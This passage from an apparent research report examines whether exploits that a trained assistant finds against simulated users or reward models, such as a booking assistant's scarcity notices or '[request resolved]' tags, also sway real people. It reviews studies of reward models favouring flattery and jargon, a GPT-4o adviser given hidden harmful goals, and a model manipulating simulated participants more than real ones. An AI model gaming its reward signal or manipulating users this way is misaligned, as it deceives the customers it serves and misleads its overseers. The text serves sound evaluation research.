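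Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer striking results. An inflated human effect makes a simulation look more faithful than it is. Replications, such as the later studies of the gain-and-loss effect, are therefore a better guide than the original studies.

### Percentage points, log-odds and ceilings

The ratio also depends on whether you subtract one booking rate from another in percentage points or first convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a rate has little room to move. In these invented results, each pair lists the control rate first and the rate with the notice second.

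| Simulation | People | Ratio in percentage points | Ratio in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 60% | 20% → 28% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% → 60% | 2% → 5% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 90% → 99% | 50% → 59% | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In the second row, the notice adds few human bookings because few people wanted a room, but it multiplies their odds of booking by about 2.6, compared with 6 in the simulation. In the third row, the simulated and human increases match in percentage points only because the simulated customers' booking rate was already close to 100 percent.

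Percentage points better measure how many people an exploit would affect. Log-odds are better for comparing how strongly a message influences people with different starting points, provided that their responses roughly follow the S-shaped curve that log-odds are based on. If the two ratios are far apart, the starting points are probably too different for either to be reliable. The developers can then adjust the hotel's price until simulated customers book as often as real ones when neither group sees the notice, and run the comparison again.

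The simulated effect can't be calculated in log-odds when every simulated customer books, because the log-odds of 100 percent are infinite. But the rule of three gives a lower limit. If 100 out of 100 book, the true rate could be as low as about 97 percent. With a control rate of 20 percent, the simulated effect is then at least 4.9 in log-odds. The human effect in the first row is 0.44, so the ratio is at most about 0.09. More conversations might reduce that upper limit, but they can't give an exact ratio unless some customers decline.

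Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how a ceiling can hide a model's sensitivity to wording. In Huang's equation, the probability that a model endorses a course of action is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is how far the model already leans toward the action, from −1 to 1, and m is how hard the wording pushes the model. The plus sign applies to wording that favors the action, and the minus sign to wording that works against it. A small s means the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

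Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If θ is 0, meaning the model leans neither way, the two wordings give 73 and 27 percent, a difference of 46 points. If θ is 0.8, the same push from the wording gives 99 and 95 percent, a difference of only 4 points.

Huang found both true and apparent robustness in recent models. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet changes of wording hardly moved it. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias but was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. In the fitted equation, its small average came from two larger pushes in opposite directions. A simulated user can likewise seem immune to an exploit if all the test conversations concern hotels it would book anyway.

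Standardized effects, which researchers often use for ratings, can mislead in a different way because they divide the change in the average rating by the spread of individual ratings. Suppose an exploit raises the average rating by 0.5 points in both groups. If the standard deviation is 2 for people and 0.5 for simulated users, the standardized effects are 0.25 and 1.0. That looks like a fourfold exaggeration, although the raw change is the same. Because simulated users' answers often vary too little, it is worth calculating the ratio from raw ratings as well.

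### Omission bias and the habit of answering "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is one of the clearest comparisons of models and people on the same questions. It measures omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better result, and yes-no bias, a tendency to give the same answer however the question is phrased. A model with yes-no bias might answer "no" to both "Should I cancel the trip?" and "Should I keep the trip?"

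*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four studies. In the first, 285 people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the second, with 474 new participants, the researchers reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The third used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

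In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Omission bias is well known in people, so this looks like an exaggerated human tendency. The models also had a yes-no bias, but people did not show it systematically, so it does not look like an exaggeration.

In the Reddit dilemmas described in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models. A gap as small as the human one can come from chance or ordinary sensitivity to wording, so it isn't evidence that people have a weaker form of the models' habit. Dividing it by the models' gaps would still give a ratio between 0.14 and 0.47, which could be mistaken for mild or moderate exaggeration.

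In the problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. Inaction therefore raised the models' rate by about 49 percentage points and people's by roughly nothing, a transfer ratio near 0. Because the models' rate had almost no room to rise further, 49 points may understate the models' bias toward inaction. A simulation's bias toward inaction can thus exaggerate a human tendency in one kind of problem and have no human counterpart in another.

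The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Both biases were strong in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version without that training or in Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Most simulated users run on chatbot-trained models, so they may well have both biases.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize this measurement of omission bias because it uses only 13 dilemmas, a few models and one kind of moral conflict, between achieving the best outcome and obeying a rule. They wrote 218 pairs of scenarios that cover ten kinds of conflict. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer and a friend is ready to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" to both "Will you have your friend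 do it?" and "Will you stop your friend?" favors doing nothing, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

Among eight models, the share of answers showing omission bias ranged from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0 percent for Gemma 3 12B. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49.1 to 11.0 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash's low rate doesn't mean that it was consistent, because it chose to intervene in both versions in 22.7 percent of pairs, the highest rate of the eight.

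These rates can't give a transfer ratio, because Lee and colleagues didn't test people. They also kept only scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate of omission bias was about 30 percent in these scenarios and 12 percent in the discarded ones, so comparing the 30 percent with a human rate from ordinary dilemmas would make the models look more biased than they are. And "no" always means inaction in these pairs, so a model that tends to answer "no" would appear to have an omission bias. The larger set of scenarios covers more conflicts than the original study did, but it doesn't separate omission bias from a bias toward "no".

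Huang separates the causes of a yes-no bias further. When a model answers "no", it may be rejecting the proposal, favoring the word "no" or picking the option in a certain position. Huang varied these independently in 1.35 million trials with ten recent models. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and balanced their order, it favored approving over rejecting by 0.42. A discount based on the yes-no test would not correct for that preference.

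If simulated customers accept an offer when the assistant asks "Shall I book it?", developers can try asking "Would you rather keep looking?" as well. They can also let the customers reply freely and have another model record their decisions. Huang tried this with moral dilemmas, and two judge models agreed on 99.3 percent of the decisions.

### Size and direction by kind of bias

Early tests had already found biases opposite to those seen in people. *A Warning for AI Biases at Work*, a 2024 study from the Wharton School, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as simulated participants in six experiments, with 40,000 trials in total. It found that GPT-3.5 reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them. GPT-4 reversed anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's estimates toward it. In the experiment on gains and losses, GPT-3.5 chose the risky option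 85 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 3 percent. Both models are obsolete, but the results show that even the direction of a bias can differ between two models from the same company.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a more regular pattern in twelve models from 2023 and 2024. They asked the models six questions about preferences, such as how people weigh gains against losses, and ten about beliefs, such as how people draw conclusions from evidence. For each question, most people give an answer that economists consider irrational.

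More advanced models gave more humanlike answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one of the six preference questions, while Claude 3 Opus matched it on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. In a separate forecasting task, smaller models overestimated how long trends would last, as people do, while larger models' estimates were close to correct.

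This difference could greatly affect an exploit's transfer ratio. Suppose the assistant writes that prices have risen three days in a row, so the customer should book now. People may wrongly see a trend, while a customer simulated by a strong model may recognize that three days mean little. The transfer ratio would then be above 1, and training a policy on that simulation might never produce the trick. With the same simulated customer, a message about losing a discount could have a ratio near or below 1. However, Bini and colleagues counted how often a model matched the typical answer, so their results show which biases the models share with people but not how strong those biases are.

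A simulation can also exaggerate one influence while missing another. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used profiles from three surveys to simulate how people respond to misinformation. The overall distribution of simulated answers roughly resembled that of the human answers, but the simulation overstated the link between believing a false claim and sharing it. It also gave too much weight to a person's attitudes and past behavior, and little weight to their personal network.

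This kind of error makes people seem more predictable than they are. The scarcity notice may have a huge effect on a simulated customer whose profile describes an anxious traveler, and almost none on a calm one. Real anxious travelers may respond only slightly differently from calm ones, and a friend's opinion of the hotel may matter more than temperament. Multiplying every simulated response by the same number would shrink the effect of anxiety but wouldn't add the effect of the friend's opinion.

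Larger models may reduce some of these errors. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models with the Qwen3 architecture that differed in size and training computation. More computation improved predictions of survey answers, choices in psychology experiments and people's later answers in a long-running study of Americans. The trend was strongest for the psychology experiments, where it explained 97 percent of the variation in the models' average error.

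Many tasks depart from that average. For at least a third of the psychology tasks, Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to bring improvement. They found weak results for risk aversion and for tasks where people apply what they learned about one reward to related ones. They then fine-tuned seven models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the collection of experiments used to train Centaur. On four of the five tasks that were hardest to improve, the largest models were still not significantly better than the smallest.

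Ziems and colleagues used only multiple-choice tasks and, for the trends, only models without chatbot training, so their findings may not apply to a simulated customer in a chat. They also measured how well the models predicted choices, but a model can predict risky choices badly by being either too cautious or too bold, and these errors need opposite corrections.

A newer model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7 percent of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of about the same size, cooperated in every round. In another game, which tests how many steps ahead players think, larger Qwen3 models came steadily closer to human choices, but no comparable trend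 appeared elsewhere in the study. A ratio that developers measured on one simulated user may therefore be useless once they switch to a newer model.

### Features that reward models overrate

When an exploit raises a reward model's score, researchers can measure the exaggeration by comparing that score with human approval. The punctuation marks and empty openings that fooled some model judges had no content for people to like. Length, jargon and flattery are harder to assess because people sometimes prefer answers that have them.

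*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. A language model rewrote each original answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. These two rewrites formed the pair, so side effects of rewriting were less likely to favor one answer. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the answers too.

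The reward models disagreed with people in only about 15 percent of pairs for list formatting, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. On average, then, the model rewarded features that people slightly disliked. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences, but this doesn't mean the model tripled a human preference, because the correlations have opposite signs.

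In the tests of agreement with the user, the general-purpose models preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people showed no overall preference, choosing it about half the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did but disagreed with them about many individual pairs. Matching overall rates therefore don't show that a reward model judges flattery as people do, because both could choose the flattering answer half the time but in different pairs.

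Some of these preferences may have come from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the human raters in that data chose it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 percent of the time. The raters may have chosen the answers with jargon for other qualities, such as accuracy, while the reward model learned to give higher scores for the jargon itself. In that case, the model would be exaggerating a real pattern in human choices without capturing the reason for it.

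Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by training them on examples where the answer with the feature was worse. The average gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the models still disagreed with people on 32.5 percent of individual pairs, down from 39.4 percent. A correction can therefore bring the overall rate much closer to the human rate and still leave most of the individual disagreements.

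### Predicting how far people change their minds

These comparisons all use tasks simpler than a conversation designed to influence someone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an exploit by measuring how an AI adviser with hidden goals affected 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal that was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

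Four language models then read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second one. The correlation between predicted and actual change was between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the model and on whether it also received the person's profile. That is well above chance, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The models' typical error was 20 to 22 points, only slightly better than predicting the average change for everyone, which would have produced an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes.

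They also made different systematic errors on the same conversations. GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 to 1.6 points, while Llama 3.1 70B overestimated it by 1.9 to 2.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash also overestimated it. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost no average error without the profiles, but its individual predictions were still no better than the others'. Llama was worse at predicting the effect of harmful goals than of beneficial ones, because it overestimated how much the harmful goals would change people's beliefs. Since many exploits resemble the harmful conversations more than the beneficial ones, a correction based on both kinds could be too small.

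Manipulation detectors were poor predictors of how much people changed. Shen and colleagues applied prompts from earlier detectors to all the conversations and compared the scores with the size of each person's change. The best prompt, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.137, and the other eight were between −0.05 and 0.04. The detectors may still recognize manipulative language, as their developers intended, but their scores wouldn't show whether the booking assistant's message influences people or is harmless.

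The study is a limited guide to simulated users. The four models predicted a reader's rating from a finished conversation and never played the person in it. The ratings came immediately afterward, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. The researchers also avoided high-stakes topics, and no one had optimized the messages against a simulation.

### Whether a single correction factor can work

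The evidence doesn't support dividing every simulated effect by two, or by any other fixed number. People and models differ by different amounts for different biases, and sometimes in opposite directions. The factor would also depend on the model, the wording of the question and the scale. Even within the nudge experiments of Cherep and colleagues, two models overreacted to early suggestions and underreacted to late ones.

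A narrower correction can be reasonable. Suppose a booking site has tested five sales messages on real customers and reruns the tests on its current simulated customers, with matching controls and starting rates. The transfer ratios are 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and −0.10. Their average is 0.21, so the site might expect an exploit with a simulated effect of 40 points to raise real bookings by about 8 points.

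The spread matters more than the average. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, the 95 percent range for a sixth, similar message is

0.21 ± 2.78 × 0.256 × √(1 + 1/5)

The 0.256 is the standard deviation of the five ratios, and 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample this small. The range is about −0.57 to 0.99, so the effect on real bookings could be anywhere from a fall of 23 points to a rise of 40. The average is a rise of 8 points, but five past messages are too few to tell whether bookings would rise or fall.

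Measuring more messages of the same kind would narrow the range if their ratios were similar. The site would have to measure the ratios again after changing the simulated customer's model or prompt. Even with these measurements, the exploit's true ratio is probably below the average for messages that people wrote, because training selected the exploit for its effect on the simulation.

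## Trying the exploit on other simulators

Before paying for an experiment on people, developers can try the exploit on a different simulated user. The exploit wasn't selected using that simulator, so if its flaws differ from the first simulator's, it gives a fresh estimate of the exploit's effect.

### Replacing the user and the judge

The developers have to freeze the policy before running both the exploit and the control on the new simulated customers. If the booking assistant kept training on these customers, it might find a new trick, and extra bookings would then show only that these customers have their own weakness.

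If a separate model grades the conversations, the developers also need to test the exploit with only that judge replaced, and with both the judge and the simulated customer replaced. These invented results show how many points the exploit adds to a score out of 100, depending on where the weak point is.

| Simulated customer | Judge | Weak point in the original customer | Weak point in the original judge |
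|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 40 | 40 |
| New | Original | 4 | 38 |
| Original | New | 39 | 5 |
| New | New | 3 | 4 |

Developers who tried only the last combination would see the effect disappear without learning why. If they replaced only the customer, they might see 38 points remain and conclude that the exploit works on customers in general, when it works on the judge.

Some recent simulators make the simulated user and the judge hard to separate. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users trained to write a private evaluation of the assistant before each message, including a rating from 1 to 5. The rating can serve as the training reward, which removes the need for a separate judge and cuts computation by more than half. But replacing such a user also replaces the judge. To separate them, developers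 can keep the simulated user's messages and have another model rate the transcripts.

Neither kind of rating can safely replace a person's. On real conversations, the ratings from these trained simulators had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.45 with reference ratings that Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred from the conversations. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 when it played the user.

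### Near copies and informative replacements

How much a new simulator adds depends on what it shares with the original.

| Replacement | What it shares with the original | Value as a check |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with a new seed | Everything except chance | Shows only whether the effect was luck |
| A larger or newer model from the same family, with the same prompt | The prompt and much of the training | Low |
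| Another company's model, with the same prompt | The prompt, the habits of a helpful assistant and much of the same web text | Moderate |
| A model fine-tuned on people's messages | Some web text, and perhaps the underlying model | High, if the original was a role-playing model |
| A statistical model fitted to people's choices | Almost nothing | High, if it covers the situation |

Dezfouli and colleagues made a swap of the last kind when they exchanged adversaries between a simple learning algorithm and their model of people.

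Simulators with different names may have learned from the same people. The fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues, the self-rating simulators of Naous and colleagues, and UserLM all learned from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The simulator in *MIMESIS* learned mainly from the datasets collected for *ODYSSIM*, so the simulators in those two papers also share training data.

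A bigger role-playing model also seems to be nearly a copy of a smaller one. Suh and colleagues trained assistants against three versions of one role-playing simulator: an older model with 14 billion parameters, and newer ones with 14 and 32 billion. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, these assistants beat the untrained one in 61, 60 and 63 percent of comparisons, so the stronger models made no significant difference. With fine-tuned simulators, going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the figure from 68 to 75 percent. These results measure the assistants' quality, not whether the simulators share weak points, but they suggest that the assistants learned much the same things from all three role-playing models.

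### Higher scores with every simulator, but not with people

All the simulators in the main experiment by Suh and colleagues ran on the same 14-billion-parameter model, so only the method and the data differed. The simplest role-played a user from a short description of what the user wanted. Another version opened with a message written by a real person, and a third also had a randomly chosen personality trait, such as being impatient. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on people's messages. A second fine-tuned simulator, used only in the tests, was trained on later conversations with newer ChatGPT models.

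The researchers trained copies of one small assistant in different ways, then tested each copy with all five simulators. The table gives the judges' average ratings out of 100. The copy in the last column trained by writing single replies to recorded conversations, without a simulated user.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with the simplest role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Trained on recorded conversations |
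|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 87.8 |
| Role-player, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 87.5 | 85.3 |
| Role-player, real first message and random personality | 63.1 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 83.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 | 80.9 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 88.5 with that simulator but 72.9 with the fine-tuned one. The untrained assistant's score also fell, from 68.5 to 60.9, so part of the drop was not due to training. The trained assistant's gain over the untrained one shrank from 20 points to 12. It shrank gradually as the simulators became less like the one used in training, to 19.6 points with a real first message and 16.7 when a random personality was added. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with all five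 simulators.

Short test conversations can hide such differences. Suh and colleagues compared two assistants, one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the other with the role-player that opened with a real message. The gap between the assistants widened as the conversation went on when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed about the same when the role-player did.

In the study with 283 people, each participant worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one. Against the untrained assistant, the role-player's assistant won 50.6 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), and the fine-tuned simulator's assistant won 58.1 percent (54.3 to 61.8).

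The tests on other simulators ranked the two trained assistants correctly. But on an unfamiliar simulator, the role-player's assistant scored 72.9 against the untrained one's 60.9, while people saw no gain. A developer who relied on those tests would have expected people to prefer the role-player's assistant to the untrained one.

The judges may explain this, because the ratings in the table seem to come from the same two judge models that supplied the training rewards. The assistant could have learned behavior they rate highly whoever plays the user. This is more plausible because the assistant trained on recorded conversations gained between 19 and 22 points with all five simulated users, though it had never trained with one. An assistant can therefore make a large gain by doing what the judges reward, without learning to handle a particular kind of user.

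Some of what the judges reward is probably real quality. On WildBench, where three other models check replies against a list of requirements, the assistant trained on recorded conversations beat the untrained one 67.9 percent of the time. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player beat it only 55.4 percent of the time, which is much closer to the human result. But WildBench uses recorded conversations instead of a simulated user, so it doesn't show how much of the change is due to the new judges.

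The simulated conversations also covered many kinds of request, including coding and math, while the participants only did writing tasks. The assistant might have improved at other things and stayed the same at writing. There is no fixed way to convert 12 points on a judge's scale into a win rate, and the human result is consistent with a true win rate of almost 55 percent.

The researchers could separate these explanations by having the training judges grade the participants' conversations. If the judges preferred the role-player's assistant but the participants didn't, its higher scores would come at least partly from the judges. If the judges didn't prefer it either, the tasks or the simulated users would be the more likely cause.

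### When a program does the grading

In *LOGIGEN*, the agent that trained with the more predictable customer improved at first when GPT-4.1 played the customer, then got worse. A program did the grading, which stayed the same, so the change of customer must have caused the poorer results, not a judge.

Tests on saved versions of the agent show when further training stopped helping with other customers, whereas a single test at the end of training would have shown only which agent was better. Developers can test an exploit the same way. If its effect keeps growing with the original customers but shrinks with new ones, the policy is probably adapting to quirks of the original simulation.

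The same caution applies to the main result in *LOGIGEN*. Its best agent completed 79.5 percent of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user in both training and testing. Several of the competing agents were tested with GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o as the user instead, so part of the lead may come from testing the agent with the same simulator it trained with.

### Nine simulators that agree

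In October 2026, *MIMESIS* reported a test with a larger panel. The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, which had learned from human conversations and from people's notes about what they were thinking. They tested both agents in eight environments, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. Five were general-purpose models and four specialized simulators.

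The agent trained with the new simulator had the higher overall score with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. The researchers then added a coaching method, in which a model turned the simulated user's private thoughts and replies into advice for the agent. This raised the average to 31.1, and scores again improved with all nine.

That is good evidence that the agent learned more than the habits of one simulator. But *MIMESIS* acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the gains carry over to people, and that simulators from different model families may share biases.

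Another result in the paper shows what a shared bias could look like. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 percent of customer-service tasks with real users, but between 82.4 and 84.4 percent when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the users. The three simulators agreed to within 2 points, but all overestimated the agent's completion rate by about 20 points. However, Zhou and colleagues got the same human figure with an agent based on GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused that figure, part of the gap may come from the newer agent.

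The averages also don't show disagreements within the panel. The environment most like an exploit rewards the agent for changing the simulated user's opinion. The table compares the untrained agent with the coached agent.

| Simulated user | Untrained agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| HumanLM-8B | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Sotopia-7B | 48.8 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 57.5 | 68.7 |
| Ditto-8B | 50.4 | 56.7 |
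| Osim-8B | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.8 | 28.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |

Training made the agent more persuasive to five of the simulated users and less persuasive to three. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the role, so its zeros don't measure anything about the agent. A developer who used only one or two of these simulators could have concluded either that training made the agent more persuasive or that it made it less so, and a majority vote wouldn't show which group is more like people.

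Even if an exploit works on every new simulator, that can be weak evidence that it would work on people. Suppose the exploit is equally likely to be real or an artifact. If it is real, every new simulator responds. If it is an artifact, there is a 20 percent chance that it relies on a flaw all the simulators share, in which case they all respond. Otherwise, each has an independent 10 percent chance of responding.

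If the exploit is an artifact, the chance that a single new simulator responds is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.28. The chance that all nine respond is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1⁹, or about 0.2. Because the two explanations started out equally likely, the probability that the exploit is real after such a result is 1 / (1 + the chance of that result from an artifact).

| Evidence | Chance of it if the exploit is an artifact | Probability that the exploit is real |
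|---|---|---|
| One new simulator responds | 0.28 | 78% |
| Nine respond and may share a flaw | 0.20 | 83% |
| Nine respond and their errors are independent | 0.28⁹, or about 0.00001 | 99.999% |

The eight extra simulators raise the probability by only 5 percentage points, and adding more of the same kind would never raise it above about 83 percent. A tenth simulator of a different kind would help much more. If it had a 30 percent chance of responding when the other nine share a flaw, its response would raise the probability to about 94 percent. The 20 percent is invented, but shared flaws exist. For example, many image-recognition networks misclassify altered images that people recognize correctly.

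### When the exploit fails on another simulator

If the exploit works on the original simulator and not on a new one, it depends on something the two don't share. That could be a flaw in the original or a human weakness that the new simulator lacks.

*MIMESIS* describes one recorded conversation in which an assistant told an English learner that two sentences were missing commas, then gave corrections without the commas. The learner thanked it. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the learner, all three questioned the explanation. An exploit based on confident but false explanations could therefore fail with all three models and still work on people.

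A simulator can also behave so consistently that an exploit can't change what it does. In one of the paper's retail tasks, the instructions described the customer as reluctant to share personal information. A real participant asked why the agent needed a name and ZIP code, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them without asking, while the larger of the paper's own two simulators kept refusing and asked for a transfer. A reassuring message might persuade a hesitant person like that participant, but it would have no effect on simulated customers who always comply or always refuse.

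Other failures have more trivial causes. A refusal like Claude Opus 5's can look like resistance to persuasion, and refusals may be especially common with manipulative messages, so developers need to count them separately. The conversation may also end too soon. Suh and colleagues found that their role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned one usually stopped where the real user had. An exploit that takes five turns to work could fail on the fine-tuned simulator because the simulated user has already left.

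Holding the policy fixed causes another problem, because training fitted its exact wording to the original simulator. The new customers may respond to scarcity only when it is worded differently. If the original wording fails, developers can try a few dozen paraphrases before concluding that the new customers lack the weakness. They should try equally varied versions of the control, since the best of many paraphrases will look effective partly by chance.

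The most useful precaution is to test the new simulator on something known to work on people. If a booking site has found in a randomized test that an ordinary low-stock notice increases real bookings, the notice should also increase bookings by the new simulated customers. If it doesn't, their failure to respond to the exploit is only weak evidence that people wouldn't respond to it.

Several such tests show roughly how much a failure should count. Suppose the new simulator responds to 60 percent of the messages that work on people and to 10 percent of artifacts. If the exploit was equally likely to be real or an artifact before the test, a failure lowers the probability that it is real to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31 percent. If the simulator responds to 95 percent of the messages that work on people, the same failure lowers it to about 5 percent.

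## Designing a test on people

Tests on other simulators can provide evidence for or against an exploit being real, but only an experiment on people can measure its effect on them. A badly designed experiment can show a false effect or miss a real one, and some exploits are too harmful to try on anyone.

### Groups, outcomes and measures

Suppose the developers want to know whether real customers respond to the bracketed tag "request resolved". They recruit people to plan a trip in a chat with the assistant and randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

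| Group | What the assistant writes before its offer | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | "[request resolved]" | Measures the response to the exploit |
| Matched control | "[request received]" | Keeps everything except the supposed trigger |
| No tag | Nothing | Shows whether any official-looking tag has an effect |
| Known human bias | An ordinary low-stock notice | Shows whether the experiment can detect an effect that people do have |

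The supposed trigger is the suggestion that the matter is settled. The matched control drops only that suggestion and keeps the brackets, length and official tone. If both tags raise bookings equally, people are responding to official-looking text in general. Without the third group, the developers would miss this, because the results from the first two groups would be the same under either explanation.

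The low-stock notice guards against a misleading null result, as it did in the tests on other simulators. Paid participants who aren't spending their own money may not care which room they get, in which case neither the tag nor the notice would change their choices.

The developers should also choose one main outcome, such as a booking within ten messages, and publish it with their planned analysis before collecting any data. If they measured 20 independent outcomes and the tag affected none of them, they would still have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant result.

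A test that measures only people's choices can miss subtler responses. *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a brain-imaging study, found that noise designed to fool image-recognition networks didn't affect people's judgments of what a picture showed, though their early visual cortex may have processed it differently from ordinary noise. But an exploit works only if it changes people's choices, so the main outcome should still be whether the policy achieved its objective.

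Simulated customers then have to go through the same experiment, with the same offers, possible answers and rule for counting a booking. A live assistant makes this harder because it adapts to whoever it is talking to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones. If that happened here, a low transfer ratio could mean that people saw less of the exploit, not that they resisted it. Pasting the same tag into every conversation avoids the problem. A separate test with the live assistant can show what would happen after deployment.

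### The dispute over altered images

An optimizer can make small changes to a picture that cause an image-recognition network to misclassify it. Vision researchers have argued for years over tests of whether such pictures also fool people. Here the network corresponds to the simulated user, and the altered picture to the exploit. The results have depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

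In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, then showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The participants chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. With so little time, people make mistakes even on normal pictures, so a small effect of the alterations can show up in their answers.

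More mistakes could simply mean that the alterations made the pictures harder to see. As a matched control, the researchers flipped the same pattern of alterations upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern distorted the picture by the same amount but hardly ever fooled the networks. People made more mistakes with the original pattern than with the flipped one. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes.

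In another condition, neither answer choice was correct. For example, people saw an airplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and had to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted answer more than half the time for all three kinds of picture. Poor visibility can't explain that, because it wouldn't favor one wrong answer over the other. With unlimited time, though, people generally recognized the altered pictures correctly.

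Zhou and Firestone (2019) made a broader claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, which studied a different kind of picture. They showed 200 people 48 meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. For each pattern, people guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One was the network's real label, and the other was drawn at random from the labels of the other patterns. People picked the real one 74 percent of the time.

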